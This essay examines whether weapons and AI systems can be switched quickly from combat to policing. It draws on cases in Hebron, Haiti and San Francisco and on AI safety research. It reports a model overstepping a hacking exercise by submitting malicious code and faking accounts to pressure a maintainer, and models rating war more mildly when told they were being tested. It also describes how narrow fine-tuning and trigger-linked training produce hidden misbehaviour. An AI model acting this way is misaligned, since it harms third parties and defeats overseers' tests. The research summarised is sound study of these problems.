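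Protests followed, and on 6 December the supervisors voted unanimously to ban such use for the time being. They also sent the issue back to a committee, so they could still allow it later in limited cases (Fortune's *San Francisco bans killer robots week after authorizing deadly force* (2022)). Gordon Mar, a supervisor who switched sides, said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to POLICE Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022).

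During that week the permission changed and then changed back, while the robots, their software and their operators' training stayed the same. The robots were remote-controlled bomb-disposal machines, but *Autonomous Force Beyond Armed Conflict* (2023), a philosophy article, points out that much of the media coverage wrongly treated them as autonomous weapons. This confusion probably helped the protesters, because a campaign against "killer robots" brings to mind a machine that decides for itself, whereas the policy would have left each decision with a police officer.

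Still, some objections also apply to remote control. Stanley (2022), in *It's Simply Too Dangerous to Arm Robots*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that officers who can use force at no risk to themselves will use it too often and more carelessly. Stanley also noted that American police generally agreed that drones should not carry weapons at home. Boston Dynamics, a leading American maker of legged robots, forbids customers to arm them and says it will revoke the license of any who do, according to Stanley. Manufacturers can therefore withhold permission too, though Ghost Robotics had already built a legged robot with a rifle for the military.

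### The gun above the Hebron checkpoint

Hebron comes closest to the change the AI argument predicts, because the weapon there came from a company that also supplies armies with aiming systems for combat. The city is in the West Bank, which Israel has occupied since 1967, so Israeli soldiers were policing people under occupation, not fellow citizens.

In September 2022 the Israeli army mounted a remote-controlled weapon over a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, where Palestinians and soldiers had often clashed. AURDIP's *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint* reproduces the report in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that brought the weapon to wide attention. The weapon could fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets, but the army said that it would fire only the bullets during the pilot, and that it would not use live ammunition.

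That autumn, twin turrets also made by Smart Shooter stood on a guard tower above Al-Arub, a refugee camp near Hebron. Witnesses there described tear gas as well as sponge-tipped bullets, according to *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Reports of what "the Hebron gun" fired sometimes combine accounts from the two sites.

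### What the software did and what the soldier did

Smart Shooter's systems use image processing to find and follow targets. In the company's rifle sights, the software draws a box around a target in the field of view, and the shooter presses a switch to select it and lock on (Wasserbly, 2023, *AUSA 2023*). The West Bank turrets could also lock onto one person in a crowd, or one part of that person's body. According to the company, the gun fired only after algorithms had accounted for distance, wind and speed.

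A soldier inside a guard tower chose the target and the munition and pressed a button to fire. Smart Shooter's chief executive, Michal Mor, said there was always "a man in the loop" deciding whether a target was legitimate. She had a commercial reason to say so, but the army's and reporters' accounts were consistent with hers. The guns were therefore remote-controlled with automated aiming, not autonomous. The OECD's *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint* (2022), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, wrongly gives the impression that the gun fired by itself.

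The published descriptions do not mention any software that could tell a stone-thrower from a shopper. The army argued that the system's aim would let soldiers hit less sensitive parts of the body and avoid bystanders. That would help with stray rounds, but the worst failures on Bloody Sunday, including Lance Corporal F's, were decisions about whom to shoot, which a better sight would not have changed.

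Distance from the crowd could help more than accuracy, because a soldier behind a wall has less reason to panic than a paratrooper who thinks he hears the IRA firing. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper at a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that automated systems could reduce violence because they have better aim and no emotions. He also expected that, without international norms, someone would eventually give such systems lethal weapons.

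Keeping soldiers safe can also make force too easy to use, as Stanley warned. Residents of Al-Arub said that the turrets fired without warning and repeatedly covered the camp in gas. Kamel abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old student, said the gun was "even faster than the soldiers". These accounts come from a few people in a camp that already had clashes almost every night, and the army does not appear to have published figures on shots or injuries to check them against. Sponge-tipped bullets had already caused serious injuries in the West Bank and Israel, much as plastic bullets did in Northern Ireland.

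### What had to change in Hebron

Smart Shooter had introduced a combat version two years earlier, in July 2020. The Smash Hopper was a 15-kilogram mount that let a soldier fire an assault rifle by remote control, according to Lappin, in *Smart Shooter announces lightweight remote weapon station*. The company's current brochure, *SMASH HOPPER 5000* (2026), advertises a mount for "remote ambush" and border security that can engage ground targets up to 800 meters away. The brochure lists automatic and manual modes for engaging targets but doesn't explain how much the automatic mode leaves to the operator.

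Nobody has publicly identified the Hebron weapon as a Smash Hopper. If the company did adapt its combat mount, it would have had to replace the rifle with a launcher and adjust the aiming calculations, because a sponge-tipped round flies more slowly than a bullet and drops sooner. The software that tracks a person could have stayed almost the same. These changes would take little engineering, and none of them would build knowledge of policing into the system.

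Soldiers still operated the gun, and the army itself authorized its use. The residents had no vote over the army. Issa Amro, a Palestinian activist in Hebron, objected that the army was testing a product on civilians, and Human Rights Watch and the Israeli group B'Tselem also criticized the system. The criticism does not seem to have stopped the pilot. A photograph in Global Voices' *Israel is using surveillance technology to subjugate and target Palestinians* (2024) shows the weapon still in place two years later. Who Profits, a research center that tracks companies involved in the occupation, also lists one of the guns at Aida, a refugee camp in Bethlehem.

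The army's next plan went beyond less-lethal weapons to live ammunition. In December 2024 Israeli Army Radio reported that the army would install dozens of remote-controlled gun towers at settlement entrances and other points in the West Bank. The system, made by the Israeli company Rafael, is called Roeh-Yoreh, or "See-Fires". The army had used it since 2008, but only along the Gaza fence, according to Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank, report says*. People in command centers would still control the guns, according to The New Arab's *Israel expands use of dystopian technology in the West Bank* (2024), and the operators would come from the 636th Reconnaissance Unit. The stated purpose was to stop armed attacks and infiltration, not to manage protests, but the same army does both in the West Bank.

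Tear gas drones did spread from the occupied territories to policing at home. The Israeli army began using them on demonstrators in Gaza in 2018, and by 2021 Israeli police were using them on demonstrators inside Israel. The payload was already designed for crowds, so the police needed little besides their own operators and permission.

### Explosive drones in Haiti

Far more people have died in the best-documented recent case, in Haiti. Since March 2025 Haitian security forces and private contractors have attacked gangs in Port-au-Prince, the capital, with quadcopters (small four-rotor drones) carrying explosives. Human Rights Watch, in findings reproduced by Small Wars Journal (2026), counted at least 1,243 people killed in 141 operations up to 21 January 2026, an average of almost nine per operation. The dead included 17 children and 43 adults who were not believed to belong to any criminal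 group, according to the Associated Press.

On 20 September 2025 a drone exploded near a sports complex where children had gathered because a gang was handing out gifts. It killed nine children and one other person who was not a gang member. Drone attacks then rose from 29 between August and October to 57 between November and late January, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*.

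The drones were new to Haitian policing and carried a weapon of war. Reports of the Human Rights Watch findings do not describe drones choosing their own targets, and the group's suspicion that some strikes were deliberate killings outside the law also implies that people chose the victims. The hardware was simple but not always safe. In August 2025 one drone exploded by accident at a police base and killed two officers, according to Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes including 60 civilians* (2026).

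Haiti's government created a task force for the drone strikes, outside normal police oversight. It brought in Vectus Global, the company of former US Navy SEAL Erik Prince, which sent nearly 200 people. Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé allowed the company to operate in Haiti, and the US State Department licensed it to export its services there (Peoples Dispatch's *Over 1200 killed in drone strikes in Haiti* (2026)). The task force was still at work in late November 2026, according to a Haitian Times article reprinted in Carroll's *Bullets Flying in every Direction in Haiti* (2026).

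An explosive drone cannot arrest anyone, calm a crowd or use the least force necessary, so it is even less suited to policing than an infantry company. The government still used the drones more and more. Its police were losing to gangs that had overrun much of the capital, so it was probably not looking for a machine that behaved like a police officer. The British government likewise kept soldiers in Derry even though they were poorly suited to policing.

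### Which obstacles gave way

Hardware was the easiest obstacle to overcome. Dallas police adapted their robot during a single stand-off, and Haiti's task force needed only small drones and explosives. San Francisco was the only place where permission was harder to get. A law there had forced the police to publish their plans, and the officials who approved those plans answered to voters. In Dallas, a police chief could decide alone in an emergency. In Hebron and Port-au-Prince, the people living under the weapons had little or no say.

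One city's reversal is weak evidence that public objection can hold for long, especially since the supervisors had approved the policy before they changed their minds. The objections were also only partly about whether the machines were fit for the job. Mar worried about setting a precedent, while Stanley thought remote force would hit the wrong people. A machine that handled suspects better would answer Stanley's concern but not Mar's.

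The officer, soldier or contractor at the controls of these machines still judged whether force was justified, and could refuse to fire. A combat soldier who sees everyone in the street as an enemy will probably see them the same way on a screen, so the outlook of combat troops remains a problem with remote-controlled weapons. Only software that made the judgment itself could remove that problem, and it would need the right outlook too.

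## How an AI system is switched from combat to policing

In Dallas, Hebron and Port-au-Prince, a person decided when to use force, so giving each machine a new job took little more than a payload and permission. If software made that decision, an army moving a machine from a battlefield to a protest would also have to change how the software assesses people. No army seems to have announced such a change. The best evidence on how it would work comes from tests of large language models, AI systems that process and generate text and that some armed forces already use for planning.

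### Four ways to change the job

An army could give the system new instructions, change its settings for when force is allowed, replace one of its software modules, or fine-tune its AI model and copy the result to every unit.

Giving an AI system new instructions takes minutes. A language model follows instructions written in ordinary language, and whoever runs it can put the same text before every task. To prepare a machine for a protest, an officer could delete the description of the enemy and paste in the card that Oregon's guardsmen carried. Small changes in wording can have large effects. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios set five factors (chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic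 cost) to low or high, which gave 32 combinations. Half of the requests opened with an extra sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values". That sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and the rating fell for every model.

But the sentence did not clearly make the models more careful about civilians. After adjusting for the narrower range of the lower scores, Chupilkin found that the models gave much less weight to the chance of winning and to domestic support, but almost the same weight to civilian victims. The drop in scores also ranged from about 5 points for one model to about 27 for another, so an instruction that works on one model may do much less on another. The experiment used a cue about testing and a decision about war, so it is evidence of how sensitive models are to wording but provides little evidence of what a policing instruction would do.

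Settings are numbers and lists that the software follows regardless of its instructions. They might fix how certain the machine must be that someone is armed, which munitions it may fire, or whether a human must approve each shot. Some differences between war and policing are easy to turn into settings. Commanders at home cannot declare a group hostile, so engineers could delete that category, and they could also block warning shots. Standards such as "last resort" and "minimum necessary" are harder to turn into settings because they are not numbers.

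A setting that works in battle can also fail in a crowd because so few people in a crowd are dangerous. Suppose the software recognizes 99 percent of armed people and wrongly flags 1 percent of unarmed ones. On a battlefield with 1,000 fighters and 1,000 civilians, it flags 990 people correctly and 10 wrongly. In a crowd of 2,000 with two armed people, it flags those two and about 20 unarmed people, so ten of every eleven alarms are false. Engineers could require more certainty before the software raises an alarm, but it would then miss more armed people.

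Swapping a module depends on how engineers have divided the software. In many robots, one part finds people and objects in the camera picture, another follows them, another chooses what to do and another moves or aims. The company behind the Hebron turrets could have kept its tracking software and changed only the aiming calculations. For an autonomous machine, an army would replace the part that chooses. That part can use only what the others pass to it, so replacing it may mean replacing several others too. If the recognition software only labels people as armed or unarmed, a new policing module cannot detect that someone is trying to leave and cannot find a way out. It would treat a packed crowd like the one at Peterloo as refusing to move.

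Changing instructions, settings or modules is reconfiguration, which leaves the underlying model as it was. Fine-tuning trains the model on new examples, which alter its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The model then shows the new behavior without being instructed to. Armed forces already have a fine-tuned model, though it was adapted for military use rather than away from it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists Defense Llama, which Scale AI made by fine-tuning Meta's general-purpose Llama 3 for military planning. It proposes courses of action to officers and does not fire weapons. Fine-tuning is also the hardest change to inspect, because an officer can read a setting or an instruction but not billions of altered numbers.

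### What retraining costs

The National Guard plans to train about 23,500 soldiers for crowd control, at five days each. That is 117,500 soldier-days, repeated every year if the course is annual, and the total grows in proportion to the number of soldiers. A developer needs to fine-tune a model only once and then copies one file to each machine. For illustration, the table uses ten minutes for a technician to install and check each copy, and an eight-hour working day.

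| Size of force | Soldier-days for a five-day course | Times a developer fine-tunes the model | Technician-days to install it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,500 | 1 | about 10 |
| 23,500 | 117,500 | 1 | about 490 |
| 100,000 | 500,000 | 1 | about 2,080 |

Even these installation figures are probably too high, since networked machines can update at the same time. Giving the ten-thousandth unit the same training as the first takes far less work with software than with soldiers, though this is a narrow comparison. The British Army had to retrain its battalions before a tour of Northern Ireland and often again afterwards, whereas an army with AI-driven machines could store the combat and policing versions of a model side by side and load either.

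The comparison leaves out much of what developers have to do. Soldiers start the course already able to recognize a frightened child, understand an insult and walk around a parked car. Developers have to build these abilities into a machine before the equivalent of five days' extra training is useful. They also have to collect examples of good policing, pay for the machines and test the result.

Copying also spreads mistakes. At Kent State, 28 guardsmen fired and others on the same hill did not. In Derry, one company of paratroopers killed people while another from the same battalion fired no shots. Identical machines in the same situation would tend to do the same thing, so a flaw in one would probably be in all 23,500. A correction would reach all of them just as fast, but only after somebody noticed the flaw.

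### Launchers and sensors

A software update can train a combat machine to use restraint, but it can't add less-lethal weapons to a machine that carries only a rifle or an explosive charge. The law of war bans tear gas, so combat machines are unlikely to carry it, and armies would have to buy and fit launchers and stock ammunition. Missing equipment helped delay the National Guard for hours in Los Angeles in 1992. But a government that had already bought and stored launchers could fit them quickly, so this obstacle slows the first switch far more than later ones.

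Crowd control also requires physical force short of shooting. Soldiers or police can push people back, lift a protester who has sat down in the road, or handcuff someone. A turret or small drone can broadcast a warning or fire a projectile, but it can't do any of these things. A robot that could carry a struggling person without hurting them would be a different machine from one that carries a gun.

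Machines would be better than soldiers at some parts of sensing but not others. A range finder would have shown at once how close the students at Kent State were to General Canterbury's men. A drone that filmed the riot in Derry from the beginning might have tracked who had thrown stones, whereas Support Company could not tell rioters from marchers when it drove in.

Combat sensors mostly have to find people who are hiding, often at long range. At a protest everybody is in plain view, and the harder task is judging what they mean to do. A raised arm may hold a stone or a phone, and a surge may be an attack or an attempt to escape gas. Bernard McGuigan was waving a piece of cloth when a soldier shot him. Software can learn such distinctions if developers have enough recordings of real crowds, labelled by people who understood what was happening, but dangerous moments are rare and not all of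 them are recorded.

### How many encounters prove a machine safe

A government that wanted evidence before it sent machines onto the streets would have to decide how rare wrongful force must be, and then test for it. If no failure occurs in n test cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains this rule to surgeons, who might wrongly conclude that a complication they have not yet had never happens.

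The rule follows from a short calculation. If a machine uses force wrongly in a share p of encounters, the chance that it gets through n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. A tester wants that chance to be no more than 5 percent, so that a clean record would be surprising if the true rate were as high as p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

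To show with 95% confidence that an AI system's wrongful-force rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 encounters to support the same claim, and with two failures about 63,000.

Allowing wrongful force in 1 of every 10,000 encounters is not an especially strict standard. A fleet of 500 machines, each dealing with 20 people a day, would have 10,000 encounters daily and use force wrongly about once a day on average. The fleet could complete a test of 30,000 encounters in three days, but the test would be run on the public.

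Developers would prefer to run the encounters in simulation, where 30,000 take little time, but the calculation works only if the test encounters are independent and resemble real ones. Thirty thousand versions of one simulated street corner count as far fewer than 30,000 independent tests, and a clean record in a simulator bounds the failure rate only in that simulator. Chupilkin's result adds another problem, because models that gave milder answers when told of a test might pass one and then behave differently in real policing.

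Fast retraining makes it harder to rely on a system's clean record, because after each round of fine-tuning that record describes an older version. Engineers can reasonably keep relying on earlier evidence after a small change such as a corrected aiming table. To do the same after fine-tuning, they need evidence that small changes to the model have small effects on its behavior.

Holding only machines to this standard would be unfair. Nobody required Michigan's transportation battalion to complete 30,000 faultless encounters, and a multi-day exercise could not show such a low failure rate. With soldiers, commanders rely on long experience of how people in general behave after training, and on being able to question a soldier who did something odd, but they have no comparable experience with armed AI.

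### Training that spreads beyond its subject

A small change to a model can also alter its behavior outside the task it was trained on. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks where every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As they expected, the model learned to write insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. Its answers on unrelated subjects also changed. Some asserted that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology or offered violent advice. On a set of selected questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, meaning roughly that they were harmful or hostile to people in ways its developers never intended. The original model gave no such answers. The share rose to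 about half with the more capable GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect, which the researchers call emergent misalignment.

For an army, the most important results of this experiment come from its controls. Models trained on secure code did not become malicious, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when a user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that a model learns the intent behind its examples as well as their content. If so, a machine trained on lawful combat, with the reasons for each attack stated, might still behave well elsewhere. The risk would be greater if a government's examples included unlawful killings.

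A later study, *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), put models through repeated cycles of bad and good training. It reproduced emergent misalignment, but the effect depended heavily on superficial features of the training examples. Recovery also depended on such features. Most of the rapid recovery that models had seemed to make after a little good training disappeared once the researchers controlled for the length of the answers. This weakens the claim that narrow training reliably ruins a model and, equally, the claim that a developer can quickly repair one.

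Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, found that the damage from fine-tuning on a narrow task was broad but uneven, with some questions drawing far worse answers than others. None of the training schedules they tried made the model clearly better behaved without teaching the task less well. Patterns of activity inside the model before fine-tuning helped predict which answers would go wrong afterwards. If the same holds for armed machines, developers could focus their tests on the situations most likely to cause failures, though they should not expect predictions made for chat questions to carry over to street scenes.

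### Whether old habits survive a new role

The British Army's retrained soldiers still expected an attack, and a retrained AI system could also keep some of its combat behavior. The closest experiment is in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which took models trained on insecure code and gave them up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation, as a developer might do to repair them. The models could then pass as well behaved on the standard questions, but the bad behavior returned when a request resembled the earlier training, for example by asking for the answer as Python code.

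Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training had a similar result. With 20 percent insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22 percent of the time when requests had the coding format, and GPT-4.1 did so 31 percent of the time. Without the coding format, the rates stayed under 0.4 percent for GPT-4o and 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1, even when bad examples made up most of the mix. The researchers also trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. One model gave harmless replies to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its replies were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

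For a machine moved from war to policing, the cues that bring back combat behavior would be gunfire, smoke and running people. It could behave perfectly through weeks of quiet patrols and many tests, then return to its combat habits when a protest turned violent. Colonel Wilford knew that his paratroopers would move forward and look for the enemy if they thought they were under fire. Commanders can anticipate that reaction in infantry, but the cue that sets off a model may be as trivial as the word "fish".

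Mixing harmless examples into harmful training data can even strengthen a bad habit, although earlier work had suggested that they would dilute the harmful data or at worst leave its effect unchanged. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples in which a model cheats on a task to pass its grading, each with an instruction that passing was the only goal. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time under that instruction, up from 4.3 percent before training. When the cheating examples made up 20 percent of the training set and honest answers to similar tasks made up the rest, the rate rose to 15.7 percent. Under an ordinary instruction, it stayed at 4.5 percent.

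Their explanation is that the model cannot tell, from bad examples alone, which feature of them goes with the bad behavior, the kind of task or the special cue (the trigger). Clean examples of the same task without the trigger settle the matter, and the model ties the behavior to the trigger. They put this into a formula for L, the share of the trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger:

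L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ is the number of bad examples, n꜀ is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the bad ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500) and 5,000 bad examples, L is about 3 percent without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to about 76 percent. In a corresponding experiment, where the trait was answering in German and the trigger was the name Michael, the rate rose from 0 to 72 percent.

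The experiments mainly used two small models and data that the researchers had built for the purpose. Among the types of clean data, closely matched examples had more effect than general instructions, and math problems had none. An army's policing examples would probably resemble its combat examples quite closely, since both would show people, streets and a decision about force.

A conditional habit is, in a sense, what an army wants from a machine with two roles, which should fire in battle and hold back in a city. Clarke and colleagues give some reason to think mixed training could teach this well. The danger is that the model may learn the wrong sign of battle. If most of the combat examples contain smoke and few of the policing ones do, it may learn to fire when it sees smoke, and tear gas it had just used could then set off its combat behavior.

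None of these experiments trained a model on combat decisions and then on police work, so they show one way habits can survive, but not that combat habits would. Developers can also do something that armies can't do with soldiers, which is to keep a copy of the general model from before any combat training and make the policing version from that. The policing version would then have no habits from combat training to fall back on. It would still need its own tests, and the government would have to do the work before a crisis. A government that waited until crowds were in the streets might have only the combat version, and would be tempted to give it new instructions, which leave the old training in place.

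### Tests of decisions about force

Drinkall tested how models use force by having GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 command countries through 90 simulated multi-turn crises in three regions. All three attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90, so an army's choice of model would partly determine how many civilians it put at risk. On Drinkall's scale, the average civilian harm the models accepted per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

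These were general models without military training, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the rates are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The rise in accepted harm over time is harder to dismiss, because an all-night protest is also a sequence of decisions in which each side reacts to the last one. Tests for police work have begun to appear, including *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making*, a 2026 framework that tests language models in police action scenarios. A proper test of switching would run one system through both combat and police scenarios, before and after the change of role.

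The most troubling recent evidence comes from a July 2026 test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, though no real harm resulted.

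The institute then replayed the situation in a safe setting. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often went ahead even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In its written reasoning, the model often treated the targets as part of the simulation, for reasons that did not hold up. Models from other companies had similar problems, to a lesser degree.

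Hacking is very different from crowd control, and the exercise had asked for an attack. But this is the failure that would matter most in a machine moved from combat to policing a city, because the model often went ahead even though it could answer correctly, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Testing a model on the rules would therefore not be enough, because it can give the right answers and still cause harm, just as many of the paratroopers in Derry had the Yellow Card and broke its rules.

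### Machines compared with frightened soldiers

Defenders of armed machines can argue that the machines should be compared with the soldiers who would otherwise be there. Soldiers facing crowds have often been tired, scared or confused, as at Kent State and in Derry, while a machine, as Paul Scharre pointed out, has no emotions. A machine also doesn't need to defend itself, which may be its greatest advantage. The rules for soldiers at home let them use force to protect themselves, and most of the bad shootings began with somebody who believed he was in danger. A government can order a machine to stand still while people throw stones or even shoot at it, and risk only the price of the machine.

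This argument holds as far as fear is concerned, but Drinkall's models had no fear either, and they accepted more harm as the crises went on. No one seems to have compared machines with frightened people in the same situations. The human record is also better than the famous disasters suggest. About 10,000 guardsmen patrolled Los Angeles in 1992. They fired 20 rounds in three incidents, and the only killing was judged to be self-defense. If each guardsman dealt with ten members of the public, which is a guess, they had 100,000 encounters without a known wrongful shooting. By the rule of three, their rate of wrongful shootings was then probably below about 1 in 33,000. That is a tougher standard than 1 in 10,000, which machines would need 30,000 clean encounters to meet. The Los Angeles record would not include wrongful force short of shooting.

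Developers release more capable models several times a year, and a more capable model should read a scene better, but it won't necessarily show more restraint. Emergent misalignment was strongest in the most capable models that Betley and colleagues tested. Anthropic investigated several cybersecurity incidents involving its models and found two recurring faults: the models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. The company considered these cases more serious than the milder cases in its earlier safety reports.

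Developers can correct a known fault faster than an army can. Every Marine unit would need its own session with the police to learn what they mean by "cover me", whereas one update could correct the fault across a whole fleet overnight. However, the updated version would not yet have been used with a crowd.

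## Does AI remove the barrier? Arguments and proposed replacements

A ruler who mainly fears that his soldiers will disobey might accept a machine that nobody has tested on a crowd. Most writers who warn about governments using armed AI at home have such a ruler in mind. They worry that machines won't refuse orders as soldiers can, and they say little about how well either would handle a protest.

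### Rulers who no longer need soldiers

Heather Roff, who studies autonomous weapons, made an early version of this argument in 2016 on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog. Most of the debate then concerned war, and Roff pointed out that dictators would have strong reasons to buy such weapons for use at home. She started from a theory that leaders survive by satisfying a "winning coalition", the people whose support keeps them in power. The men who carry out a dictator's violence expect money or status in return, and he has to fear their dissatisfaction. A leader who could automate repression would no longer have to reward these men or worry about them turning on him.

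Roff considered the objections that a leader would still need institutions full of people and that terror rarely works for long. She accepted that both might hold in some countries, but replied that every system of repression so far had depended on people, and that even a few successes without them would attract imitators.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), extends the worry to democracies and doesn't assume that anyone plans a takeover. They describe two ways security forces tie a government to its people. A government can't antagonize its forces too much, or harm the part of the population they come from too much, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders, as individuals or as whole organizations. Automation weakens both ties. The same technology could also help a state predict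 unrest and stop it before protest put pressure on the government.

The fullest account is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argue that a coup today requires soldiers to cooperate, and that military AI loyal to one person would remove that need. The army would not have to be fully automated, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out. A head of state could openly insist that the machines obey him, or a developer could secretly train them to be loyal to one person. Their scenarios assume robots that can fully replace soldiers and AI that surpasses the best human experts.

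A recent case supports them on the value of refusal. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent special forces to the parliament building, where protesters had gathered. Various commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something much worse, according to Forethought's 2026 post *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Special forces are among the soldiers least like riot police, but any doubts about their fitness for the task evidently did not stop Yoon from sending them.

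### What unfitness adds

The dictator in Roff's argument would accept a machine that handled crowds badly, as long as it obeyed. So these arguments could be right even if combat troops were excellent at police work, or if no leader had ever hesitated to use them. Kulveit and colleagues come closest to the claim about quick refitting when they write that AI systems can be "rapidly retrained for new tasks", but they were discussing why businesses would replace workers.

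A coup begins with military tasks, such as holding government buildings and keeping other units away, which combat troops or combat machines can do well. Crowd control matters later, if hundreds of thousands of people fill the streets and stay there. A force that can only shoot must then either massacre them or retreat. In Beijing in 1989, crowds blocked the army in May, and the army killed people in June. Machines refitted for crowd control could clear the streets without a massacre.

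That option would be even more useful to a leader who is not attempting a coup, such as one who wants to break up protests in the months before an election. Most of his officials would desert him if he ordered a massacre, but he might get away with using tear gas every weekend.

Combat troops' unsuitability for crowd control can also make refusal more likely. An officer ordered to clear a square with rifles knows that people will probably be killed and may refuse, but has less reason to refuse with a trained unit, shields and gas. Governments could make refusal less likely in this way long before AI, and China may have done so when it gave the People's Armed Police riot units after 1989.

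Remote control could weaken the barrier further. A reader's comment under Roff's post suggested that riot-control robots could replace police with a smaller number of operators, working from a handful of places. A few armed loyalists could manage them, and digital records would show what each operator did. The soldier operating the Hebron turret could refuse to fire, as an infantryman can. But a supervisor can replace one operator in minutes, which is much easier than replacing a battalion that refuses.

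### Dead civilians as the price of restraint

Some scholars expect autonomous weapons to save lives in war. According to Roff's post, Müller and Simpson think the weapons would be better at distinguishing soldiers from civilians and keeping harm proportionate. Paul Scharre expressed a similar hope about the Hebron guns and crowds.

If this is right, it is a problem for anyone who valued the informal barrier. Any caution officials learned from soldiers' unfitness came from soldiers killing people, as at Kent State and in Derry. Nobody would propose keeping guardsmen badly trained so that a president hesitates to send them, and it is hard to see why a government should keep its machines bad at the job for that reason.

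This position accepts that combat troops police badly, but it does not depend on leaders having held back for that reason. If officials sent the troops anyway, as they did in most of these cases, the deaths did not lead to restraint, and the case for better machines is stronger.

A critic can object that total deaths depend on how often a government deploys as well as on how many people die in each deployment. If machines cut deaths per deployment by a share r, they save lives overall only while governments deploy less than 1/(1 − r) times as often as before. That limit is five times as often for an 80 percent cut and twice as often for a 50 percent cut.

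Five times may not be a safe margin. GAO's figures show that the National Guard went out about 4 times a year in the two decades before 1965 and about 38 times a year from then until late 1971, nearly nine times as often. Most of that increase probably came from the riots of those years and not from any improvement in the troops, so the figures show only how much the number of deployments can change.

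Death counts also leave out the harm of suppressing protest. The same comment under Roff's post noted that robots could make it easier to suppress demonstrations without creating "powerful symbols", partly by using more nonlethal force. A government that disperses a hundred lawful rallies with sponge-tipped bullets may kill nobody and attract little attention abroad, but it has still stopped people from protesting lawfully.

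The argument is strongest where a government will send armed forces regardless. Britain was not going to leave Derry in 1972, and a force there that fired less would have been a clear improvement. The argument is weaker where officials have a choice, as they did when they decided to break up a peaceful rally at Kent State. It also assumes that the machines would behave better, which nobody has tested.

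### Law and politics as the real restraint

A third view is that laws, courts and public opinion kept troops off the streets, and that soldiers' unsuitability for police work never did much to limit their use. Better machines would therefore remove little of the barrier. Recent American events support this view, because the law restricted the use of troops regardless of their skill at crowd control. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, judged that the Supreme Court's ruling on Chicago left the statute Trump had used to take over the Guard "essentially unusable" for enforcing his immigration policies, because the Posse Comitatus Act still applies to troops called up under it.

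The Posse Comitatus Act would probably restrict armed machines too, because it covers any part of the Army and its wording doesn't distinguish between soldiers and robots.

However, the law leaves wide gaps. *President Trump Holds the Legal Cards on the Use of the Military*, an essay written after an Oregon ruling, argues that such rulings matter little because the president has stronger powers in reserve. These include the Insurrection Act and the "protective power", a claimed constitutional authority to use troops to protect federal staff, property and functions. The essay notes that some of these powers are easy to trigger, have no built-in check by Congress, and call for judges to defer to the president. The law also allowed the deployments to Kent State, Derry and Los Angeles in 1992, so it doesn't restrain governments in cases like those.

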